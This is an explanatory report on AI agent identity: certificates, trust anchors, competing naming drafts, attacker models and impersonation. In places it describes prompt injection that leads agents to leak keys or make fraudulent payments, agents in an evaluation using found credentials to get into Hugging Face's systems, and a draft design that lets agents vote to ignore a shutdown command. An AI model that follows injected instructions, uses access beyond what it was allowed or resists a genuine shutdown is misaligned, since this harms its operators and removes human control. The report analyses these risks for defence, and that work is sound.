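# Security threats to the trust anchors of AI agent identity

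## How an AI agent proves its identity, and what the proof rests on

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a language model, that acts on its own towards a goal someone gave it. Companies use agents to buy supplies, book travel and settle invoices, and much of this work involves one company's agent sending requests to another company's server. The server's operators need to know which company is responsible for a request and whether that company's agent actually sent it.

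An AI agent usually has an identifier, the name it is registered under, and a secret key it uses to prove that the name is its own. Identifiers belong to a namespace, a set of names issued under one set of rules so that no two agents share a name. A registry records the identifiers, their keys and their current status. A relying party is whoever checks an agent's identity before dealing with it. Every check a relying party can run ends at a key or record that it accepts without further proof, called the trust anchor. An attacker who controls the trust anchor can pass any agent off as any other, so the security of the whole namespace depends on it.

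The cryptography involved is decades old, and every secure website relies on it. The proposals for naming agents are much newer, and most are drafts by individuals or a few companies.

### Keys, signatures and certificates

A key pair consists of a private key, which its owner keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. In ES256, a widely used signature scheme, the private key is a random number *d* of about 256 bits, and the public key is a point *Q = dG* on an elliptic curve, where *G* is a fixed starting point shared by all users. Computing *Q* from *d* takes a tiny fraction of a second, but recovering *d* from *Q* would take an ordinary computer about 2¹²⁸ steps by the best known methods, which is infeasible. A large quantum computer would make it feasible, and designers have begun to plan for other schemes.

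The owner of the private key *d* can sign a message *m*, which produces a short string *s = Sign(d, m)*. Anyone with the public key *Q* can then compute *Verify(Q, m, s)*, which returns yes if *s* was made with the matching private key from exactly this message, and no if even one character of the message has been changed. Someone who has collected thousands of the owner's signatures still cannot produce a valid one for a new message.

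A relying party that receives *Q* and a valid signature learns that the sender holds *d*, but not who the sender is. A certificate supplies the sender's name. It is a signed statement that ties a name to a public key, with the dates between which the statement holds and some limits on the key's use. The organisation that signs certificates is a certificate authority. A certificate is one kind of credential, which is any signed statement that ties an identifier to a key or a permission. Access tokens, discussed below, are another kind.

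The authority signed the certificate with its own key, and the relying party must find out whose key that is. Often a second certificate, signed by a more senior authority, ties the first authority's name to its key. Together the certificates form a certificate chain, which usually has two or three links. Authorities do this partly so that the most senior key can stay locked away while a junior key does the daily signing.

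### Where the chain stops

The key at the top of the chain is *pk₀*, and the certificates below it name the keys *pk₁* to *pkₙ*, the last of which belongs to the agent. The relying party verifies the first certificate with *pk₀*, the second with *pk₁*, and so on, and then verifies the agent's own signature with *pkₙ*. No step verifies *pk₀* itself, so if every verification succeeds, the agent's key is genuine provided that *pk₀* is.

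That key is the trust anchor. RFC 5280, the internet standard for certificates of this type, treats it as an input that the relying party must have before checking starts. RFC 6024, a companion document on managing trust anchors, describes an anchor as a public key plus associated data that limit what the key is authoritative for. For example, a company could accept a supplier's key as an anchor only for names under the supplier's domain. The private half of the anchor's key pair is the root key.

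A root key usually comes in a certificate signed with that same key. This signature doesn't prove who owns the key, since anyone can create a key pair and sign a certificate for it under any name. The anchor's authority comes from how it reached the relying party. Makers of browsers and operating systems ship a list of public roots with their products, and a company's engineers or a software package may add others. Anyone who can write to that list can make the relying party accept false names without breaking any cryptography. Two relying parties with different lists can also reach opposite verdicts on the same agent, even if both follow the procedure correctly.

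### A payment agent at a shop's server

Suppose a company owns the domain example.com and runs a payment agent at payments.example.com. The agent sends a shop's server an order for forty office chairs and asks to charge the company's account. The shop is the relying party. Some weeks earlier, the company obtained a certificate that ties the name payments.example.com to the agent's public key, and the shop's engineers installed the root public key that sits at the top of that certificate's chain.

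The server starts by sending a challenge, a long random number it has never sent before. Without one, someone who had recorded an earlier order could send the same bytes again, and the signature would still be valid.

The agent's software then signs a text containing the challenge, the shop's name and the order, and returns the signature along with its certificates. The challenge shows that the signature was just made. The shop's name prevents a dishonest third party from using the signature at a different shop, and the order fixes what the company has agreed to buy. The server verifies the signature with the public key in the agent's certificate.

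The server then checks the certificate chain. For each certificate, it verifies the signature with the key one level up, compares the validity dates with its clock, and confirms that the issuer had permission to issue certificates. It also compares the name in the last certificate with the name under which the order arrived. This step is easy to leave out, but without it an agent with a valid certificate could pose as another agent. If the chain does not end at the root key that the shop's engineers installed, the server refuses the order.

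A certificate can pass all these checks even if the company has recently reported its key stolen, so the server also looks up the credential's current status. This lookup has several weaknesses of its own. The server then makes its decision using the shop's rules, which cover whether the customer has an account, how much it may spend, and what happens to unusual orders.

On the web, TLS, the protocol behind the "s" in "https", does the first three steps automatically. Usually only the server presents a certificate, but in mutual TLS both sides do, so the shop learns the agent's name while the connection is being set up. Unlike in the scheme above, the agent's signature doesn't cover the order, which is sent later through the encrypted channel. It covers the opening messages of the connection, which contain fresh random values from both sides. The shop can therefore be sure who is at the other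 end, but if the company disputes the order six months later, the shop has no signed order to show an arbitrator. Designs meant to handle such disputes add a separate signature on the order itself.

### Names that rest on domains

None of this determines which names agents should have or whose key should be at the top. One group of proposals uses domain names and so builds on the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's distributed directory of names and their records.

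*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent an identifier that combines a version number with a domain. The payment agent's identifier would be ans://v1.0.0.payments.example.com. To register the agent, the company sends a Registration Authority its domain, the agent's version, at least one network address for the agent, and a certificate request. The authority makes the company prove that it controls the domain by putting a particular value in the domain's DNS records or on its web server. The company generates the agent's private key, and the authority never handles it.

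The company then holds two certificates. One comes from an ordinary public authority, covers the plain domain name and works like any website's. The other, the Identity Certificate, covers the full name with its version number and must come from a private authority, because the industry rules for public certificates forbid names of this form. No browser or operating system ships with the private authority's root, so the shop must install it, and that root is the trust anchor for the agent's side of the connection. Courtney and colleagues plan for their software kit to install it. At first the kit adds the root of a single Registration Authority, and later it would fetch a bundle of the roots of all authorities that comply with the rules.

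When the payment agent connects, the shop's server sends its own certificate and requests one in return. The agent presents its Identity Certificate, and the server verifies it against the private root. If the shop's server is also in the namespace, the agent can check it at one of three levels. Bronze is the ordinary certificate check. Silver adds a comparison with a fingerprint of the certificate that the server's owner publishes in DNS, in a zone signed with DNSSEC (a system that signs DNS records, with its own chain of trust up to the DNS root). Gold adds a lookup in a public append-only log of registrations. Each level adds a different trusted party, so a forger would have to defeat all of them. The level describes what a client checked on one occasion, not a fixed property of the agent. If the client cannot reach the log, it falls back to Silver and records the downgrade. DNSSEC is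 also optional, and a domain without it gets only a warning at registration.

The version number addresses the risk that a supplier passes a security audit and then replaces the model behind its agent, while the certificate stays valid and the address stays the same. ANS v2 requires a new version number, registration and Identity Certificate for every change to the software. The old version stays active alongside the new one until the operator retires it, and the Registration Authority sets no deadline.

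*DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)* (Ihsanullah, 2026) describes a second domain-based design, which does without the new certificate authority. It keeps the domain name as the identifier and adds one DNS text record, which for the payment agent would be at _dnsid.payments.example.com. The record names the domain of the accountable entity, the organisation or person that answers for the agent. It also points to two keys, a status service, and a log of the agent's history, and ends with a signature.

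The main idea is to keep the two keys separate. The company signs the DNS record with its record-signing key, and the agent answers challenges with its own operational key. Both keys sign the first entry in the log, so a company cannot claim an agent whose operator never agreed, and an operator cannot use a reputable company's name without its consent. The arrangement also covers a contractor's agent that works for someone else. Ihsanullah gives the example of payroll.contractor.example, for which acme-corp.example is accountable. The jointly signed entry connects the two domains, which otherwise have nothing in common.

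Ihsanullah has the company sign its record even where DNSSEC could protect it, because DNSSEC's chain of trust runs from the DNS root through the top-level domain, and the operators of both hold keys above the company's own. They could in principle use those keys to alter the company's records. The company's signature prevents this only if the shop has the right public key for the company, and the shop fetches that key from a website vouched for by a public certificate authority. In a domain without DNSSEC, the trust anchor is therefore the list of public authorities in the shop's software, and an attacker who can tamper with unsigned DNS answers can substitute a different record, correctly signed by a different entity. Ihsanullah concedes this and calls the situation "reduced assurance". Where DNSSEC is present but fails to validate, the shop must discard the record.

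### A registry with keys held in hardware

Domain names are leased, so if the company forgets to renew example.com, a stranger may buy it and take over the payment agent's name. Drake (2026), in *Agent Identity Registry System*, cites this as a reason not to base identity on domains, and proposes a new registry whose identifiers are permanent and never pass to anyone else.

An identifier in this system looks like urn:aid:global:id-qkckh-xxtcw-cxbvp-gpskg, an example that Drake reserves for documentation. The last part contains twenty consonants drawn at random from an alphabet of nineteen, which gives 19²⁰, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵, possibilities. The alphabet omits vowels and digits so that a random draw can never spell a word or look like a lucky number, and nobody has a reason to register identities in bulk and keep the attractive ones. Readable nicknames are a separate layer and can change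 without affecting the identity.

The scheme is organised like the domain name business. A governance authority sets policy, a single Registry Operator keeps the master database, and competing companies called Registrars deal with the agents. Its distinguishing feature is enrolment. At the strongest levels, the agent's machine must contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most modern computers, or a physical token such as a smart card. The manufacturer certifies a key inside the device, and the Registrar checks that certificate against a shared list of accepted manufacturers. The Registry Operator checks that no other identity uses the same device, so a person who wants a thousand identities at this level has to buy a thousand devices. Agents without such hardware can enrol at weaker levels, the lowest of which is for keys held in ordinary software. The credential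 states the agent's level.

If the payment agent had enrolled in this way, it would send its order with an access token, a short statement signed by the Registrar that contains the identifier and the level. It would also prove, for instance through mutual TLS, that it holds the key the Registrar tied the token to. The shop would then verify the Registrar's signature. The chip makes the agent's key hard to steal, but in normal use the shop never sees the manufacturer's certificate and must rely on the Registrar's assurance that there is a chip. Drake acknowledges that the shop depends on the Registrar to have done the enrolment checks properly.

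Drake's April 2026 design allowed several registry operators and let any company with a domain run a private registry for its own agents. The October version permits only one operator for all production identities, because with several registries one chip could obtain an identity in each, and a thousand identities would cost less. This reasoning seems right, but the change puts one organisation at the centre of the system. So far that organisation exists only in an interim form, until somebody sets up the governance authority.

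The disagreement with the domain-based designs is about which risk is worse. Ihsanullah argues that a new naming system means a new trust root, which would have to build its own governance and gain adoption, while domains already have contracts, dispute procedures and software that can look them up everywhere. He deals with lapsed domains through the history log, which is meant to show which entity was accountable at a given date. Courtney and colleagues have the Registration Authority repeat the proof of domain control at each renewal and each new version, and revoke the earlier registration if the domain has changed hands. Both remedies come after the event, so the new owner of a domain has the old name until the sale is discovered. Drake's identifiers avoid that period but require trust in an institution without a track record.

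### Identifiers made from keys

A name can also be linked to a key without an outside party. In a self-certifying identifier, the name is computed from the public key, typically as a hash, a short digest that changes completely if the input changes. Anyone who has the identifier and a public key can repeat the computation to check that they match, without an authority's signature or a chain of trust. With a 256-bit hash, an attacker would need around 2²⁵⁶ attempts to find another key that fits the same name.

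In the simple form, changing the key also changes the name. The Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI), which Samuel Smith first described in 2019, avoids this by keeping a log. The identifier comes from the first entry, which contains the first public key. When the owner replaces the key, a new signed entry records the replacement and includes the previous entry's hash. The owner also commits to each next key in advance. A relying party reads the log from the beginning to find the current key. It needs the whole log and some confidence that the owner has not shown someone else a different version, so KERI adds witnesses who sign what they have seen.

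Decentralised identifiers (DIDs) are a broader category than self-certifying identifiers, though people often equate the two. The World Wide Web Consortium standardised the DID format in 2022, but the trust anchor depends on the DID method. A did:key identifier contains the public key itself and is self-certifying. A did:web identifier refers to a file on a web server, so it depends on DNS and the public certificate authorities, as any website does. Mixed designs also exist. *A DNS-Based Framework for Privacy-Preserving Identity* (Duda, 2026) combines self-certifying identifiers with DNSSEC-protected text records that bind public keys to identities, and hides the real identities behind intermediaries.

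Self-certification solves the smaller part of the shop's problem by proving that the sender controls a particular identifier. The shop still has to find out whether that identifier belongs to the company with the account, and it can learn this only from another source, such as a contract, the company's website or a signed statement by a third party. That source is then the trust anchor for the link between the identifier and the company.

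| Design | Payment agent's identifier | Record the shop consults | What the shop accepts without proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANS v2 | ans://v1.0.0.payments.example.com | Identity Certificate; optionally DNS records and a public log | Root key of the private certificate authority; for the extra checks, the DNS root and the log's key |
| DNSid | payments.example.com | Signed DNS text record, two key files, status service, history log | Public certificate authorities, and the DNS root where the domain has DNSSEC |
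| Drake's registry | urn:aid:global:id- plus twenty consonants | Access token and registry record | The registry's list of authorised Registrars and the Registrar's signing key |
| KERI, did:key | String computed from the first public key | Log of key changes (KERI), or nothing beyond the identifier (did:key) | Whatever source linked the string to the company |

### Drafts and deployments

The agent-specific designs are all Internet-Drafts, which are working documents, not standards. Anyone may submit one to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops most internet protocols, and a draft lapses after six months unless its authors renew it. The first real sign of support is adoption by an IETF working group. The IETF lists ANS v2, DNSid and Drake's registry as individual drafts, which means no working group has adopted them.

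The current text of ANS v2, by Courtney and colleagues, is dated 13 April 2026 and listed an expiry date of 15 October 2026. It replaced *Agent Name Service (ANS)*, an earlier proposal by Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025) that has expired. Ihsanullah's DNSid draft, dated 29 June 2026, is valid until the end of December 2026. Drake published the fifth revision of his draft on 27 October 2026, and it is valid until 30 April 2027. He changed its intended status from standards track in the April version to experimental in the October one. Duda's draft listed an expiry date of 3 September 2026.

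ANS has gone furthest towards actual use. GoDaddy, the domain seller where Courtney works, published the specification on GitHub in November 2025 and has launched a registry whose agents receive a badge, according to TechRadar's *Feeling swamped by all the different AI agent names*. In a press release, EIN Presswire's *GoDaddy and HOL (Hashgraph Online) Propose Open Standards for Verifiable AI Agent*, Courtney states that ANS has been running in production since November 2025. This is the company's claim about its own product, and a registry can run in production long before many shops check the names in it. The project's front page, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, offers a reference implementation and software libraries in three programming languages, but still describes the specifications as drafts under active development.

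The project also has the backing of the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects. Computer Weekly's *Linux Foundation details intent to launch Agent Name Service* reported the foundation's plan to launch ANS, and 3BL Media's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service To Bring* (2026) reported that the foundation then welcomed it on 10 November 2026. This gives the code and documents a neutral owner, but it is not equivalent to IETF protocol review.

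Evidence for the others is thinner. Drake lists his own organisation, 1id.com, as an implementation, and two services, MailPal.com and geek.au, as relying parties. In June, TMCnet (2026) carried a company announcement that describes DNSid as a submitted framework whose benefits depend on broader adoption. Each design also puts its author's line of business close to the trust anchor, though this does not make any of the technical arguments wrong. GoDaddy sells domain names, Ihsanullah's employer Identity Digital operates domain registries, and 1id.com enrols agents in the kind of registry that Drake proposes.

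### What a successful check proves

If every step on the shop's server succeeds, the shop can first conclude that somebody with access to the agent's private key produced the signature, though not necessarily the agent. A thief who copied the key could have produced it, and so could the company hosting the agent, if its staff can reach the key. Keeping the key in a chip it cannot leave limits the possible signers to those with access to the machine.

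The link from the key to a company is weaker still. An ordinary domain certificate shows that its holder controls a domain, but not that the domain belongs to the business the shop has in mind. Courtney and colleagues give the example of a payment agent that is about to wire $50,000 to a supplier. A stranger with a look-alike domain can present a valid certificate for that domain. Their draft lets a company add its Legal Entity Identifier, a code that identifies organisations internationally, but does not require it.

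The shop also knows that the signature is fresh if the signed text contained its challenge. This doesn't show that the other things the agent sends are fresh. A certificate is the same every time by design, an access token can be used for many requests during its lifetime, and a status report may have been in a cache since yesterday.

Confidence that an identifier is still valid therefore depends on how recent the last status report is. Ihsanullah's draft has the strictest rule among these drafts. The check succeeds only if the status service reports the agent as active and the report is recent enough for the shop's own policy; an older report counts as a failure. If the service does not respond, the result is indeterminate, and the shop may try again but may not treat the agent as verified. However, the status comes from the accountable company itself, which will keep reporting its agent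 as active if it has not noticed a theft. Validity has an unusual meaning in Drake's registry because no role in the system can revoke an identity. The record shows whether the agent's owner has retired the identity, and the keys and tokens attached to it can become invalid while the identity remains.

The shop knows nothing about how the agent will behave. The designs leave behaviour to others, such as auditors, reputation services and the relying party's own policy. Drake's April version compares the registry to a "birth certificate office, not a police department". ANS v2 comes closest to an exception with its version numbers, but these record only which version the operator declared and when. Confirming that the machine runs the declared software would take further evidence from it, which Courtney and colleagues leave to future work. A language model can also go wrong without any change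 of version. If the payment agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and orders four hundred chairs instead of forty, it will still sign the order with the right key, over a fresh challenge, under a valid name.

The shop can catch that order only in the last step, the decision. A spending limit would catch it, as would a rule that a person at the company must approve large purchases. ANS v2 supports such approval by carrying a person's authorisation in a separate token from the agent's proof of identity, and the shop can refuse an order that arrives without that token.

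## Who attacks an agent identity system, and what they want

A threat model describes what a system protects, who might attack it, what those attackers can do, and what the designers assume to be safe. Without one, a claim such as "this registry prevents impersonation" is unclear, because the registry might stop an attacker who can only read network traffic but not one who works at the registry.

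In the chair order, the company wants nobody else to spend from its account, and the shop wants payment for what it ships. Both depend on the shop connecting each order with the right agent. If the server wrongly refuses a genuine order, someone can place it again, but if it accepts an order from the wrong party, the chairs are gone and the company may not notice until it reads its bill. *SoulAuth* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an identity system for people and long-running agents. It treats misattribution as the central danger, meaning that a server verifies a proof correctly and then credits it to the wrong identity. The system also aims to keep old records accurate, so that a change of key or account today does not alter who appears to have placed an order last year. The shop needs such records if the company later disputes the bill.

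We assume that nobody can forge a signature without the private key, the shop's server has not been compromised, and its list of root keys is the one its engineers installed. An attacker who had compromised the server would not need a false identity, because they could mark the order as paid and have it shipped.

### Five attackers, by what they control

It makes sense to sort attackers by what they control, because a criminal gang, a rival company and an intelligence service can all do the same things with the same stolen key.

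The weakest attacker is an outsider who controls only the network between the company and the shop, and wants the company's order of forty chairs delivered to another address. Cryptographers usually make worst-case assumptions about what such an attacker can do. In the Dolev–Yao model, proposed in the 1980s, the attacker can read, delay, reorder, repeat and insert any message, but cannot produce a signature without the key. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to an automated trading agent whose rival wants to exploit its reputation. If the rival sends the victim's identifier with a forged signature, the signature does not verify. If it signs properly under its own identifier but claims elsewhere to be the victim, the attack fails as long as the trading partner looks the identifier up. The same checks protect the chair order if the shop's server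 carries out every step, so the outsider's best chance is a server that skips one, such as comparing the names.

A thief who has the payment agent's private key, perhaps from a backup or a developer's laptop, can send orders with genuine signatures. These orders pass every check until someone notices the theft, revokes the key and tells the shop. The thief can impersonate only that one agent, but if the agent can make payments, that may be enough.

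An insider at a registrar or registry can take over the same name without touching the company's key. The insider records a key of their own under payments.example.com, or issues a certificate for it, and can then sign as the payment agent. Wang and colleagues list this separately from theft, as "credential binding substitution". Keeping the agent's key in a chip does not prevent it, and the company will not notice unless it checks its own entry in the registry. A hacker with an employee's password can do the same, and a court order can force an honest employee to do it. *AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)* (Aylward, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft on the control of agents, includes an authority that is "hacked or legally compelled" among the threats.

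Anyone with the root key can pose as any agent in the namespace without altering the registry's records. This includes the organisation that legitimately runs the root and anyone who steals the key from it.

Finally, the agent itself can be a threat, because it controls whatever its operator has given it: the use of its key, its access tokens, its tools and often much of the machine it runs on. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, describes an invoice agent with broad access to a company's financial systems. Someone slips it hidden instructions, and it alters supplier records and starts fraudulent payments through a shared account, so the logs don't show who acted. The person who wrote the instructions wanted money and didn't have to steal a key, and the agent need not have had any motive of its own. An agent can also cause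 trouble without an outsider if a rule keeps it from completing the task its operator set.

### When the key holder is the problem

Some writers on agent security regard this last attacker as new. Their first premise is that a signature identifies the payment agent only if the key's holder has kept the key secret.

The next premise is that ordinary holders have reasons to protect their credentials. A company that lets its key leak loses money, and an employee who lends out a badge may lose their job. Holders also mostly accept the issuer's rules, such as reporting a theft or using the credential only as permitted, because the issuer can withdraw the credential or take them to court.

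The third premise is that these reasons don't reliably hold back an agent, and it needs the most support. Attackers can persuade an agent because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. A web page or an email can therefore contain a sentence that gets the model to reveal a key file or sign something it shouldn't. Attackers can also copy an agent, and the Kantara Initiative, an industry body for digital identity, says people can do this at scale (Biometric Update, *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*). Ramil and colleagues rightly point out that a copy of the model does not include the key. But if the operator keeps the key in a file beside the agent's software, whoever copies the whole installation gets the key too. An agent may also break the rules while pursuing its task. During a cybersecurity evaluation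 in 2026, OpenAI agents found working credentials for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and got into its systems.

If all three premises hold, the issuer has to count the holder of a genuine credential among its possible adversaries.

Security engineers have dealt with the misuse of valid credentials for decades. Employees with valid badges steal from their employers, and malware on a laptop signs with the owner's key. In the 1990s, pay-television companies fought subscribers who cloned the smart cards in their own decoders, so the holder of a credential could already be its issuer's adversary. The agent that follows hidden instructions also has a precedent. In 1988 Norm Hardy described a "confused deputy", a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file and was tricked into overwriting it by a user who lacked that permission.

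These cases show that earlier systems also faced untrustworthy key holders, but agents add new difficulties. After a malware infection, the owner can remove the foreign program and return to software they trust. Programmers could repair Hardy's compiler by making it use the user's permissions for the user's files. An agent that has followed instructions in a malicious email is still the approved software, and the next such email may work too, because nobody has a dependable way to make a language model treat some of its text purely as data. Threats of dismissal or prosecution are weaker deterrents because they reach only the operator, although a liable operator has good reason to choose its agents carefully. The same malicious sentence may also work on a thousand copies of one agent, whereas dishonest employees differ from one another.

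Nguyen and Husain (2026) provide some evidence for the narrower claim in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*. They built a set of checks that run outside the agent's language model, and tested them in a simulated group of universities whose agents handle student records. They ran fourteen attacks, each with five wordings on five language models, and repeated each combination three times, so most attacks had 75 trials. With no defence, the agents turned away an outsider without credentials in 20% of trials, only because the model happened to refuse, but with the identity check on, this rose to 100%. When somebody replaced an agent's model with another, nothing stopped it at first, but a comparison with the approved model then caught it every time.

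The checks did not clearly help against attacks that worked through the approved agent. Agents resisted hidden instructions in 51% of trials without the checks and 52% with all of them. For collusion, in which one request combines private data from two offices, the figures were 31% and 32%. When someone told an agent to override its role and disclose another office's data, resistance rose from 44% to 67%, but Nguyen and Husain treat swings of 10 to 25 points as noise.

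The exact rates deserve little weight because the five models, among them GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, are small or old by late-2026 standards, and four of them were also on the panel of models that judged the results. Resistance to hidden instructions ranged from 0% on two models to 93% on another, so a current model might do much better. The pattern itself follows from how the checks work. They compare a request with a credential and an agent with its approved version, and an approved agent that follows a bad instruction passes both checks. So the idea of the agent as attacker is less new than its proponents suggest, but the usual remedy for a compromised key holder, reissuing its keys and restoring its software, does not fix the problem.

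### Four published threat models

Four recent designs, including the one in the ATI paper, explicitly list threats, but the lists differ considerably. Ramil and colleagues use STRIDE, a standard checklist whose letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying one's own actions), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They store identifiers and keys on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Wang and colleagues list attacker capabilities and state which ones their analysis covers. Aylward, whose draft listed an expiry date of 30 July 2026, names eight threats and assumes that some agents will try to get around their controls.

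| Attacker | Nguyen and Husain (ATI) | Ramil and colleagues | Wang and colleagues (SoulAuth) | Aylward (AIGA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider on the network | Included, but the tests ran in one process, with no network to attack | Included, with full control of the network | Included, mainly as stale or repeated proofs | Not on the list of eight; the protocol authenticates every message |
| Thief with the agent's key | "Stolen certificates" are on the list; no test with a working stolen key | Outside the proof against impersonation; time limits on the agent's authority reduce the damage | Included | Not on the list; an appendix answers it with regular key changes |
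| Insider at a registrar or registry | Included, as an authority that certifies another organisation's agents | No registrar; more than two thirds of the ledger's computers must be honest | Included, as someone who attaches their own key to another's identity | Included, for a single regional authority |
| Holder of the root key | No common root; each organisation has its own | No root key; the ledger takes its place | Outside the analysis | Not on the list, although the design has a root |
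| The agent itself | Included; no defence against hidden instructions, and collusion only goes into a log | Included, as a swapped model or an agent that exceeds its authority | Left to other systems | Included, and central to the design |

Designs tend to lack defences against attacks that their threat models omit. Nguyen and Husain leave out key rotation, the orderly replacement of old keys with new ones, because they say no attack on their list needs it. But the list includes stolen certificates. They test that attack with a certificate from an authority outside the group, which the software can recognise as foreign. A thief with a working key and its real certificate would pass the check, and Nguyen and Husain concede that ATI does not detect stolen keys. Recovery would depend on revoking and reissuing certificates, and they did not measure how long this takes. Ramil and colleagues exclude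 the theft of employees' credentials as a separate problem, but an engineer's password is a likely route to an agent's key.

AIGA's main defence against the agent is a kernel, control software that the agent cannot modify and that intercepts its important actions. To guard against a hacked authority, Aylward also lets high-risk agents vote on a suspicious command, such as an order to shut down a hospital's systems. If more than 75% reject the command, the agents ignore it, enter a restricted mode and alert a board of human reviewers. Signatures on the votes prove which agents voted, but not that they voted honestly. Aylward expects some agents to resist control, and the vote gives a large enough group of them a way to refuse a genuine shutdown.

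None of the four analyses the theft of a system-wide root key. Wang and colleagues explicitly exclude the complete compromise of root keys, stored records and core software from the ordinary attacks they analyse, calling it a "foundational trust failure". Aylward specifies an offline root authority above the regional ones and lists the compromise of a single authority as a threat, but not the compromise of the root. Ramil and colleagues' design has no root key, but its guarantees about who may act, and until when, depend on an honest ledger, which is the same kind of assumption.

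Nguyen and Husain come closest to an answer, since their system has no common root. Each organisation certifies only its own agents, and the software rejects a certificate that names another organisation's agent. A thief who steals example.com's signing key therefore cannot pose as other organisations, but could still create a false payment agent for example.com that all its partners would accept. This makes each root less valuable to an attacker but leaves more roots to protect. Partners must also exchange public keys pair by pair, which takes 28 exchanges for eight organisations that all deal with one another and almost half a million for a thousand.

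Leaving the root out is reasonable in a proof, which has to start from some assumption, but it becomes a problem when a buyer reads the result as a promise about a running system. The promise that nobody can impersonate an agent holds only while no attacker has the root key, and the designers may have prepared no way to detect a compromise of that key or recover from it. A well-funded attacker would also look there first, because stealing the root key gains as much as thousands of thefts from individual agents.

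### Identities that nobody is watching

The published threat models mostly describe attacks on an agent that is in use and has an owner, but much of the risk comes before and after that period. A discussion group at the Kantara Initiative tried to extend its catalogue of identity risks from people to agents, but found the risks so different that it wrote a separate, overlapping catalogue. Kantara Initiative's *The Digital Identity Risk Universe* (2026) lists the risks as of February 2026. Biometric Update reports three that concern the life of a credential.

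An orphaned identity is one that remains after its agent is gone. Suppose the company shuts down its payment agent but leaves the agent's name in the registry and its shop account open. Nobody at the company reads the agent's logs or expects orders from it anymore, so a thief who finds the old key can use it for longer before anyone notices.

A dormant credential still works although nobody uses it. The company may have issued a one-year certificate for a trial of the payment agent and forgotten it after a week. Anyone who finds that certificate and its private key can use it just as they could use the main certificate. Agents make dormant credentials more likely because operators can create many agents, sometimes for tasks that last only a few seconds, and have no standard procedure for issuing their credentials.

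The third risk, which Kantara calls "identity drift", is that an agent's abilities change while its permissions stay the same. The shop might have allowed the payment agent to spend $10,000 a month when it could only reorder from a fixed list. A year later the company gives it a stronger model and lets it choose products and negotiate prices. Every signature and certificate is still correct, but the shop set its limit for a much simpler agent. The shop could tell from the version numbers in ANS v2 that the software had changed, but not whether the old limit still made sense. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends moving an agent to stricter controls as its abilities or access grow, which requires somebody to review the permissions at each change.

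John Fiske, who chairs the Kantara group, considers agents posing as human users one of the largest risks. An agent that logs in with an employee's password presents no agent identifier, so the shop's server would run none of its checks for agents.

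## Impersonation of an agent

Impersonation of an agent means being accepted under an identifier that belongs to another agent. An agent that logs in with an employee's password is instead impersonating a person, and a stranger who claims to be payments.example.com but is refused has only attempted impersonation. The rules of the namespace determine who an identifier belongs to, even if the registry's current entry differs. If an insider at the registry replaces a company's key with their own, the name still belongs to the company, and every order accepted under the new key is an impersonation.

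### Attacks that are easy to confuse with it

In a Sybil attack, one party runs many valid identities of its own. For example, a furniture maker could register two hundred agents and have each leave a good review of its chairs. None of them uses anyone else's name, so stricter signature checks would not detect the attack. The remedy is to make identities expensive, as Drake does by requiring a separate chip for each, or to tie each one to a person.

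Misuse of delegated authority occurs when an agent uses its own valid key to do something its owner never wanted, such as ordering four hundred chairs after reading a malicious web page. Vargas, in workshop slides on agent identity, describes such a case as perfect authentication followed by a wrong action. DataDome, which sells bot detection, documented attackers who used ChatGPT's infrastructure to send database commands to a website and used Meta's crawler to scan for security holes. A perfect identity check would have confirmed that these requests came from OpenAI and Meta, although DataDome blames the inability of websites to verify agents.

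An agent's software can also change while its identity stays genuine. If the company replaces the model behind its payment agent, the shop deals with a different program, but the same company is responsible for it under the same name. This is impersonation only if the name specifies the software, as an ANS v2 identifier does by including a version number. An agent that runs version 2 under the identifier for version 1 is impersonating the earlier version.

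To impersonate a company's agent, an attacker has to make one of four conditions fail. The name must lead to the company's key, and only the company must be able to use that key. The proof made with the key must belong to the connection in which it arrives. Whoever acts on the result, whether a person, a program or another agent, must interpret it correctly.

### From the name to the key

An attacker can impersonate an agent by registering the agent's name with the attacker's own key. The usual defence is domain validation, in which the certificate authority chooses a value and the applicant must publish it in the domain's DNS records or on its web server. In ACME, the protocol that Let's Encrypt and many other public certificate authorities use, the published value also depends on the applicant's account key, so nobody else can use it.

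This shows only that the applicant could control what the authority saw at one moment, not that the applicant owns the domain. Suppose the company once ran its agent at a cloud provider, gave up the server and forgot to delete the DNS record that points there. A stranger who rents the same address can publish the value and receive a genuine certificate for the company's name. An attacker can also divert the authority's lookup by announcing false routes on the internet. In 2018, researchers at Princeton University used this method against their own domains and obtained certificates from five authorities. Since 2025, industry rules have required public authorities to repeat the lookup from several places on the network, because a false route often reaches only part of it. Those rules do not apply to the private authorities that ANS v2 relies on for its Identity Certificates.

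Domain validation does not protect against lookalike names. A criminal who buys examp1e.com, with the digit one in place of the letter l, controls that domain and can get a valid certificate for it. The shop's software can record an order under payments.examp1e.com without any impersonation, because the criminal owns that name. Impersonation happens when an employee, or an agent that reads names as text, attributes the order to the real company.

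The shop can prevent this by storing the company's exact identifier when it opens the account and using ordinary software to compare it, character by character, with any identifier presented later. People are poor at this comparison, and sometimes they can't do it at all, because the Cyrillic letter "а" looks the same as the Latin one on most screens. Drake's random identifiers leave little room for a deliberate lookalike, but few people will read through twenty consonants. Most will go by the readable nicknames, which can also have lookalikes.

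### From the key to its holder

A correct certificate doesn't help the shop if somebody else can use the private key. Many agents are even less secure, because they have no private key for most services. They use passwords, API keys and access tokens instead. These are bearer credentials, which anyone who has the string can use.

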